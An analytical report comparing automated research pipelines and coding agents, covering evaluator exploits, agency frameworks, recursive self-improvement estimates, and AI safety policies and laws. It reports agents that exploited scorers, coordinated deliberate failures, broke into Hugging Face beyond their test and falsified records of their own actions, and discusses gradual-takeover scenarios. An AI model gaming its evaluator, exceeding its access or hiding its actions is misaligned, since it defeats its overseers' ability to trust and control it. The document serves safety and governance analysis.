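The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. The agents in the test were also asked to hack, which makes a break-in more likely than in a project on circle packing.

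### Shared pressure, different opportunities

Pipelines and agents both face pressure to raise an imperfect score. In a pipeline, this pressure comes from the search rule, which keeps whatever scores well. An agent also gets it from its instructions. AgentDiscover, for example, tells the agent that beating its target "is what this run is for". If no honest program can reach the target, the agent can reach it only through an exploit. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym were an extreme case of this. An explicit way to report that a task cannot be done might relieve some of this pressure, as long as the evaluator does not treat such a report as an ordinary failure.

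Memory can turn a small leak into a large one. On the processor task, one candidate had to reveal the data before a later one could use it. In a fixed pipeline, an exploit usually survives inside a program, and other programs inherit it when the search rule chooses that program as a parent. An agent can also pass on the idea behind an exploit without the program. In CORAL, for example, an agent that found a weakness in the evaluator could describe it in the shared notes, which every other agent could read. But this difference depends on the design, since a pipeline that put each candidate's printed output into the next prompt could leak data in the same way.

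Coordination seems to be a bigger difference. In the July incident, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have achieved as much alone. A fixed pipeline would gain little from such experiments, because its search rule normally drops a candidate that scores zero, along with any information from the attempt. AlphaEvolve's islands exchange programs, but its design has no mechanism for coordinating deliberate failures.

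The two designs also differ in reach, or access to anything outside their own workspace. In a basic pipeline, the model returns text and only the candidate programs act, so reach depends on where the evaluator runs them. On a computer with private files and an open network connection, they can do a great deal of damage without any agent. AgentDiscover runs candidates without network access on most of the container systems it supports, but on one of them it cannot switch the network off. A coding agent also has its own tools, so engineers have to restrict both the agent and the programs it writes.

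The more a system can act on, the more dangerous its persistence becomes. A fixed pipeline is persistent too, since it calls the model again after every failure, but its search rule directs each attempt at improving the score. An agent can put the same effort into getting past whatever is blocking it, such as a restriction on network access.

These differences affect how people can discover a failure. A review of the best programs can catch an exploit but not what an agent did elsewhere, so someone or something also has to examine the agent's actions. The agents in the July incident looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, they had succeeded in some places, always on a small scale.

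Reading an agent's written reasoning can help people spot misbehaviour, because the agent often writes openly about what it is trying to do. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and credits OpenAI for not training the model to make its reasoning look better. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might only have learned to hide it.

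Evaluators that check the output, score it in a separate process and protect private data would stop most of the exploits in AgentDiscover's appendix, whether an agent or a fixed rule had found them. These changes would not have stopped the public post, because the score behind it was genuine.

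## Do the words "tool" and "agent" still track the risk?

Judging risk only by the labels "tool" and "agent" can lead someone to worry about the wrong system. A coding agent that solves circle-packing problems in a sealed sandbox can do little harm, however freely it searches. A fixed pipeline that speeds up AI training is a tool that only returns code, but that code may help produce a much more capable system.

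### Five sources of risk

Harm from an automated research system can come from five of its properties:

- *Pressure on an imperfect score.* The harder a system searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find a gap between the score and what people wanted.
- *Reach.* A system with passwords or an open network connection can do damage outside its own workspace.
- *Time unattended.* In a long run, one mistake can lead to many more before anyone notices.
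- *Range of tasks.* A system that can do many kinds of work can end up in situations that nobody tested.
- *Use of results.* A correct result can still be dangerous, depending on what it is and who uses it.

The table compares an agent on circle packing with two fixed pipelines. The one that searches for molecules is hypothetical.

| | Agent on circle packing | Pipeline on AI training code | Pipeline on molecules |
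|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the search | A coding agent | A fixed rule | A fixed rule |
| Pressure on the score | High, but a short program can check the answer | High, and a speed test can miss rare errors | High, and the score only predicts what a molecule does |
| Reach | A closed container | The test machines | Its own computer |
| Time unattended | Days | Days | Days |
| Range of tasks | One problem, though the model could do much else | One piece of code | One class of molecules |
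| Use of results | An entry in a list of records | Training the next AI model | A medicine or a poison |

Suppose a drug company's pipeline scores each molecule by its predicted benefit minus its predicted toxicity. If someone changes the score to reward toxicity, the same pipeline searches for poisons. The search rule, the language model and the amount of human oversight stay the same, and the pipeline meets the same definitions of agency as before. A person would still have to make the molecule and use it, so the danger comes from what people do with the output.

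Reach can also change independently. If engineers give the circle-packing agent an open network connection, it can contact other people's computers, even though its task and its control over the search stay the same. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also had a narrow task, but they still went outside their test.

### Agency as a matter of degree

One response is to stop sorting systems into two groups. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

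- *Underspecification:* the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- *Directness of impact:* its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- *Goal-directedness:* it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning:* it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

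The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the person no longer has to say which papers matter and may no longer be able to.

By this list, AlphaEvolve is already fairly agentic. Its users supply a score but not a method, and the whole search aims to improve that score. But it has little direct impact, because engineers decide whether to install its code, and its search rule picks one parent at a time without planning ahead. AgentDiscover differs mainly in planning, since its agent can run an experiment now to choose a better candidate later.

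Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product, so Chan and colleagues describe them as autonomous but without agency. An agent in a sealed container resembles these robots in that it can work alone for days and change only a list of coordinates.

The paper uses the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but it also says that the people involved remain responsible. This fits evaluator exploitation well, because whoever wrote the evaluator didn't choose the exploit but is still responsible for the evaluator.

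The four characteristics leave out the range of tasks and the use of results, so the molecule pipeline gets the same description whether it searches for medicines or poisons.

### Profiles of two systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions and call the four ratings together its "agentic profile".

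- *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction. At level 1 the system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight at all.
- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters.
- *Goal complexity* runs from a single goal pursued directly, through goals that the system breaks into parts, to goals that it sets for itself.
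- *Generality* runs from one specific task to every human cognitive task.

Efficacy combines a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts on. Impact can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, which amounts to 1, 2 or 3 points. The environment adds nothing if it is a simulation, 1 point if the system can affect the outside world only through people, and 2 points if it acts on the physical world directly. A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment. A system with constrained impact on the physical world therefore gets 3, the same as one with intermediate impact that works through people.

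Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, at 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. They don't rate any research system, but their definitions and examples suggest these profiles for AlphaEvolve and AgentDiscover:

| | AlphaEvolve, on the code that trains Gemini | AgentDiscover, on packing 26 circles |
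|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3: it searches alone, but people write the evaluator and decide whether to install the result | 3: it searches alone, but people write the evaluator and set the target and the budget |
| Efficacy | 2: it can change one piece of code, which affects the outside world through engineers | 1: it can change only its own workspace, which engineers can reset |
| Goal complexity | 2: it pursues one goal, a shorter running time, through a long series of edits | 3: it divides the goal into ideas to test, experiments to run and tools to write |
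| Generality | 2: it handles many problems, but all of them need a program and a score | 3: its coding agent can also search records, write up lessons and build tools |

The autonomy ratings are equal because the scale measures how much a person takes part, regardless of whether fixed code or a model picks the next program. AlphaGo is the precedent, since it plays alone but people start and end its games. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that systems which merely execute predefined workflows may need little oversight. A rater who followed that could give AlphaEvolve a 1.

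The pipeline gets the higher rating for efficacy, and the agent gets the higher ratings for goal complexity and generality. These ratings are more informative than the label "tool" or "agent", but only if they are kept separate. Adding them up would give 9 for the system that changes AI training and 10 for the one that packs circles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't propose a total.

They also stress that a profile can change while the underlying model stays the same. The older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets a 3 for efficacy with tools such as browser control. AgentDiscover's rating of 1 assumes that its container works as intended. If the agent found a way to misuse the container's network connection, the rating would be wrong, possibly without anyone knowing.

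Neither scheme fully covers the five sources of risk:

| Source of risk | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on an imperfect score | Partly, as goal-directedness | No: a simple goal can have a bad score |
| Reach | Directness of impact | Efficacy |
| Time unattended | Partly, as directness and long-term planning | Partly, as autonomy |
| Range of tasks | No | Generality |
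| Use of results | No | Partly: efficacy counts effects through people, but not what the result is for |

The gap in the last row is serious for research systems, whose purpose is to produce results. A pipeline that searches for a better glue and one that searches for a nerve poison could have the same profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that raters need to analyse the sector a system works in, and they want their dimensions to support field-specific rules, not replace them. A profile would then need a fifth entry for what the system is working on.

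### Dangers without a single agent

Both schemes rate one system at a time. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an online essay from 2021, Critch argues that the danger can lie in a process that continues no matter who carries out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group can end up at the same place even if the people at the front change several times.

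Critch's main story is about companies that automate under competition. In one version, software takes over management before engineering, and in another the order is reversed. In both, firms that keep people in charge fall behind, automated firms trade more and more with one another, and people gradually lose control of the economy and finally die out. A third version, in which banks and governments act differently, ends the same way. Critch concludes that making each system safe is valuable but may not be enough, and that someone also has to reduce the competitive pressure.

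He also applies the idea to AI companies. If companies that keep their safety standards fall behind, standards can drop across the industry even though nobody wants them to. In automated research, a company might remove a review step because its rivals have removed theirs, whether it uses fixed pipelines, agents or both.

Another of his stories concerns human checkpoints. Two countries build systems that detect attacks, and each threatens to destroy the other if attacked. In one version, the system retaliates automatically after a false alarm. In the other, the system reports to officials who have public instructions to retaliate, and they do. The human checkpoint doesn't help because the officials receive the same false information and have already committed to a response.

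These stories are not evidence, and the economic one has a weak point. If every automated firm faithfully served its owners, it should warn them where things were heading and try to negotiate a way out with the other firms. The story seems to need either systems that don't do what their owners want or firms that fail to reach agreements. The second is plausible enough. A board afraid of falling behind could tell its software to stop consulting it, and obedient software would then make decisions the board would have preferred to avoid.

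### Feedback into AI development

Such a process would matter most in AI research, where the word "tool" is also least reassuring. A reviewer could have good reasons to approve each improvement, such as AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini, even if together the improvements brought a more capable successor closer.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong this feedback is to find out whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

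Their basic model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, goes up when developers can reach the same level of ability with less computing power. AI capability, $C$, rises with $A$, and more capable AI then helps people find further improvements, which arrive at a rate $\dot{A}$. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress in $A$ accelerates by itself if

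$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. It is well below 1 in most industries, because ideas get harder to find. The product is the effect of AI on its own development. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI produces better algorithms. If the first term were 0.6, the product would have to exceed 0.4. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition. The condition also doesn't depend on whether the improvements come from an agent, a pipeline or an engineer who uses a chatbot.

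To apply the model to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort per unit of capability} \times \text{gain in capability from efficiency} > 1.$$

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort behind it have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and set the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor then has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

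The best available estimate is about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, and

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09.$$

At the threshold, the same 16 points would have made researchers almost 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold.

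The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted, not only the first stage of training. If that figure were used and the other inputs stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. The margin is clearly not safe, although the tenfold rate may not be comparable with the other figures, which come from different studies and years.

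A feedback loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel already runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency, its speed can at most double. The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved probably took about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 percent. To keep the loop going, AI has to help with the parts of development that hold back the rest, and these may be the ones where results are hardest to check.

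The loop doesn't require broad ability. The paper separates the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones useful across the economy, and shows that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. This is a problem for the generality scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect highly specialised agents to be "unlikely to generate systemic effects across multiple sectors", which seems right for a system that reads X-rays but may not hold for one that only optimises training code. That system is just as specialised, but the model it helps train may be used in every sector.

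### The case for keeping the labels

The labels are still useful because agency usually comes with other risky properties. People build agents because they want systems that can get things done without asking, so they tend to give them tools, accounts and long tasks. Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *The AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, for example by running malicious code, while agentic systems can cause it directly, for example by hacking websites. The researchers also expect users to trust agentic systems more as tasks get longer and more complex. Someone who knows only that a system is an agent should therefore expect it to have considerable reach, although an agent could be confined to a sealed container.

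Systems that work as agents also tend to be the most capable ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre writes that general-purpose AI had stayed tool-like partly by design, but largely because it wasn't good enough for people to trust it with complex actions. In his example, a task has 20 steps that must all go right. A system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes the task only about half the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed 98 percent of the time, and people would have much less reason to supervise it.

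A simple line is also easier to enforce. An inspector can read the code and see whether a model or a fixed rule chooses the next step. To rate efficacy, the inspector has to judge whether an impact is "constrained" or "intermediate", and a company that wants lighter rules has an incentive to argue for the lower rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure their dimensions, and they see a case for reassessing systems regularly as their uses change. But a rule that requires a new assessment after every new tool may be too expensive for anyone to follow.

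But a simple line between workflows and agents also has loopholes. A company could wrap almost any agent in a fixed rule for picking parents, as Vesper does, and call the result a workflow.

Aguirre makes the strongest argument for taking agency seriously. He argues that power and risk are greatest in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, a combination he considered unique to humans when he wrote. A chess program is intelligent but lacks generality, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but has little autonomy. If the danger comes from the combination, it makes sense to watch closely when a developer turns a chatbot into an agent, because this roughly amounts to giving autonomy to a capable general model.

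This argument supports drawing the line at the combination, not at every agent. Aguirre's definition of "Tool AI" includes agents that are competent but narrow and controllable, so he could count an agent confined to circle packing as a tool. Feedback is also a problem for his line, because AlphaEvolve lacks the generality and autonomy that worry him but can help build a model that has them.

Autonomy also matters because it affects the speed of the feedback loop. Aguirre estimates that a round of improvement takes one to two years when people lead the research with help from AI, but only days or weeks when AI systems build their own tools. If engineers must act before each new model is trained, they have regular chances to stop. An agent that could start the next training run itself would remove those chances.

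### When the label is useful

A research system can do harm through its own actions during a run or through what people later do with its results. If $p$ is the chance of each kind of harm and $h$ its size, then

$$\text{expected harm} = p_{\text{action}}\,h_{\text{action}} + p_{\text{result}}\,h_{\text{result}}.$$

The label "tool" or "agent" is mainly useful for deciding what to watch during a run. Engineers running an agent need to watch its own actions as well as its programs, while those running a basic pipeline mainly need to watch the machine that runs the candidate programs.

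The label is misleading for the second term, $p_{\text{result}}$. The molecule pipeline may have no reach, but it still needs strict control over who can set its score and see its output. Cutting off its network access would reduce $p_{\text{action}}$ but leave $p_{\text{result}}$ unchanged.

Calling a system an agent is a good reason to find out what it can reach, and engineers who have sealed it off properly can then show that the risk is low. But people shouldn't skip this check just because a system is called a tool, since it may be working on something dangerous or on the next AI model. For AI training code, checking one result at a time isn't enough. Someone also has to add up the improvements from pipelines, agents and staff, and the people best placed to act on the total are those who decide whether to train the next model.

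## How do safety frameworks and laws treat composed systems?

AI companies decide whether to train their next model mostly under rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Governments have since added legal duties. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

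A rule can apply because of what people call a system, what a model can do, how much computing went into training it, how large its developer is, or what effect it has had. The choice of criterion matters for research systems because the same model can do much better in one harness than in another, as it did in Vesper compared with OpenEvolve. A rule based only on the model would treat those two systems as identical.

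### OpenAI: a superhuman scientist or a fivefold speed-up

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release the model.

AI self-improvement is one of the dangers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. A model can reach it either as a "superhuman" research-scientist agent or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A collection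 of fixed pipelines could contribute to that speed-up even if none of them resembled a scientist.

OpenAI intends to run its tests with the best available scaffolds, another word for harnesses. It also lists for testing agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only its own staff use them. What OpenAI calls a system could therefore affect how much of it gets tested. If OpenAI had built AlphaEvolve, for example, it might have to test the whole pipeline if it called the system an agent, but perhaps only the language model if it called it a workflow.

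*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for deciding for itself whether a model has crossed the line. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger without an outside evaluator. The essay also objects that OpenAI does not explain how a superhuman research scientist differs from current systems that beat people at narrow research tasks. Without that explanation, it is unclear whether an agent that speeds up kernels better than any engineer but chooses research questions badly would count as a superhuman research scientist.

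The framework has affected development at least once, though for a different danger. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this finding and the Hugging Face break-in as separate reasons for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The finding was about one model's capabilities, whereas the break-in involved hundreds of agents working together.

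### Google DeepMind: models inside workflows

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April, comes closest to recognising composed systems. It has two thresholds for AI research:

- *Acceleration level 1:* people have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.
- *Automation level 1:* the model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

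The acceleration level depends on a measured effect, though Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". A single gain such as AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is surely too small to reach that level, but many such gains together could.

The company expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", which describes AlphaEvolve well. Someone who steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) would therefore get only part of the system, so the framework calls for security level 3 at the acceleration level, and the stricter level 4 at the automation level. These security levels protect the weights. If the workflow supplies much of the acceleration, its code may also need protection, but the framework sets no security level for it.

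Google DeepMind seeks to test models with suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that its tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with them. It can also consider how much AI has sped up its own research. But it defines a frontier model as one trained on a large dataset and with a wide range of abilities. Gemini fits this definition, but AlphaEvolve doesn't because it is a program that calls Gemini, and Google DeepMind has no explicit duty to assess it as a whole.

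AlphaEvolve could still come under review because of how it is used. The company counts automating AI research as a high-risk internal deployment. If a model had reached either threshold, an internal body would have to find the remaining risk acceptable before staff used the model to automate AI research. Developing the model further does not need this approval.

The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement. That reliance is a particular weakness for the acceleration level, because outsiders cannot easily measure the speed of a company's research.

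### Anthropic: double the rate of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research. The company crosses it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

The second test requires twice the progress per year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, they multiply to a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring two such gains, or $9 \times 9 = 81$. In terms of the yearly rate $g$, measured so that a ninefold gain counts as 1 and an 81-fold gain as 2, the condition is

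$$g_{\text{now}} \ge 2 \times \max(g_{\text{expected}},\; g_{\text{fastest}}).$$

Here $g_{\text{expected}}$ is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and $g_{\text{fastest}}$ is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

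Anthropic has revised this test twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that the test concerns progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). In July it addressed a harder case, in which progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate but AI tools restore it to that rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

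The policy does not require a particular harness for tests of AI research. The doubling test partly avoids this problem because the rate of progress already reflects every harness, pipeline and agent in use. A company that missed a strong combination in its tests could still notice its effect on progress, but only after that effect had begun.

Anthropic has no separate duty to assess a pipeline like AlphaEvolve as a whole, but its regular risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic's policy does not define that phrase. A fixed pipeline that runs for weeks might qualify, or Anthropic might reserve the term for systems that also choose the research question.

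Another of its thresholds, which looks more like a risk profile, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue their own goals and hide what they are doing. A coding agent working on the next model could meet all these conditions. AlphaEvolve could have the same access but little ability to hide what it is doing, because its model only returns code for the next candidate.

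### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the threshold then in force. Its July assessment of Claude Opus 5 nevertheless found no dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, finding that the model was "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI.

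The system card cites outside testing by METR (2026) as consistent with this finding. METR ran the tests over ten business days using five tasks, including a budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It wanted to know whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

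METR later had much better access, examining data on training and unreleased models and interviewing staff from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's report of 5 November estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with high uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

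The gap between productivity and progress was large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even accurate answers would not count under the doubling test, because each person can work faster while the company waits for computing power or for long experiments to finish.

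The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's numbers don't settle whether it has, partly because the policy and the system card use different wording. Suppose the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8. That falls short if AI must produce the entire doubling, as the system card's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" could suggest. Under the policy, the total pace has to double, but AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase.

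The baseline is also uncertain. METR notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index behind its estimate measures tasks that are easy to check. If growth was faster in an earlier period, the policy requires a comparison with that period, and the present pace might not be double. However, the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

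Outsiders cannot resolve these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others speed up. In his statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy.

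Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic now commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. If Anthropic redacted important parts of a risk report on a model that crossed the threshold, it would have to get an outside review.

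### What the laws attach to

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. AlphaEvolve and AgentDiscover both seem to fit this definition. It sets no threshold at which a system becomes an agent, so the dispute over the word "agent" makes little difference to whether the Act applies.

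The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. It becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, for example a user interface or a search harness.

Under the EU AI Act, the duties that apply to an AI system depend mainly on its use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not AI research. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. The developer of a loop that speeds up the training of new models may therefore have almost no duties under the rules for systems.

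The Act's main test for systemic risk in a general-purpose model is training compute. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that line. The provider of such a model must evaluate it and reduce its risks. A voluntary code of practice asks these providers to test the model with the kinds of tools and scaffolding they expect it to be used with, so the assessment can take a strong harness into account.

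OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code singles out the same four risks. The framework has no separate tier for AI self-improvement, although self-improvement could lead to a loss of control.

California and New York base their rules on training compute and the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report to the state on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to closely match California's law and uses the same two thresholds.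 Neither law treats a research loop as something to assess separately.

### A loop that nobody trained

Suppose a small firm rents access to three models, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each company has tested its own model and found it below the company's thresholds for AI research. The firm connects the models in a loop with a search script, a shared database and an evaluator that measures how fast a training program runs. The loop doubles a customer's rate of progress in AI research, although no model used alone speeds it up by more than 30 percent.

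The companies' separate findings can all be correct. If $c$ is the speed-up from a system and $T$ is the threshold,

$$c(A) < T,\quad c(B) < T,\quad c(C) < T \quad \text{does not imply} \quad c(A, B, C, \text{harness}) < T.$$

Someone would have to test the combination. The duties would fall roughly as follows:

| Text | Duty of the firm | Duty of the models' developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | None | Test OpenAI's model with strong scaffolds, but not necessarily with rival models |
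| Google DeepMind's framework | None | Test Gemini in the kinds of systems people are likely to build, and monitor it after release |
| Anthropic's policy | None | Report on the risks of Claude, but not specifically on this loop |
| EU AI Act | Probably those of a system provider, with no test of research ability | Evaluate any model that poses systemic risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None as a frontier developer, because the firm trained no model | Large frontier developers follow and publish frameworks for their own models |

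Google DeepMind comes closest to foreseeing such a loop, because it tests for likely uses. But it considers its own progress good evidence because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Even without more effort, the small firm has an advantage over a Google team working only with Gemini, because it can combine the strengths of three companies' models.

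In the EU, the firm could take on a model provider's duties by retraining one of the models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the original training compute. Calling the models does not count as retraining, so the firm could run the loop for months without getting closer to the threshold. TTT-Discover's full design, which trains its model during the search, would use some training compute, but probably far less than a third of the original amount.

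The customer might notice what the developers missed. If Anthropic bought the service and Anthropic's progress doubled, its own policy could treat this as dramatic acceleration, since that test concerns the pace of progress, not who built the tools. A small laboratory with no framework would have no such test. If the firm rented models, each developer would see only the calls to its own models, and the script that joins them would run on the firm's computers. If the firm ran open models on its own computers, the models' developers would have no record of the calls.
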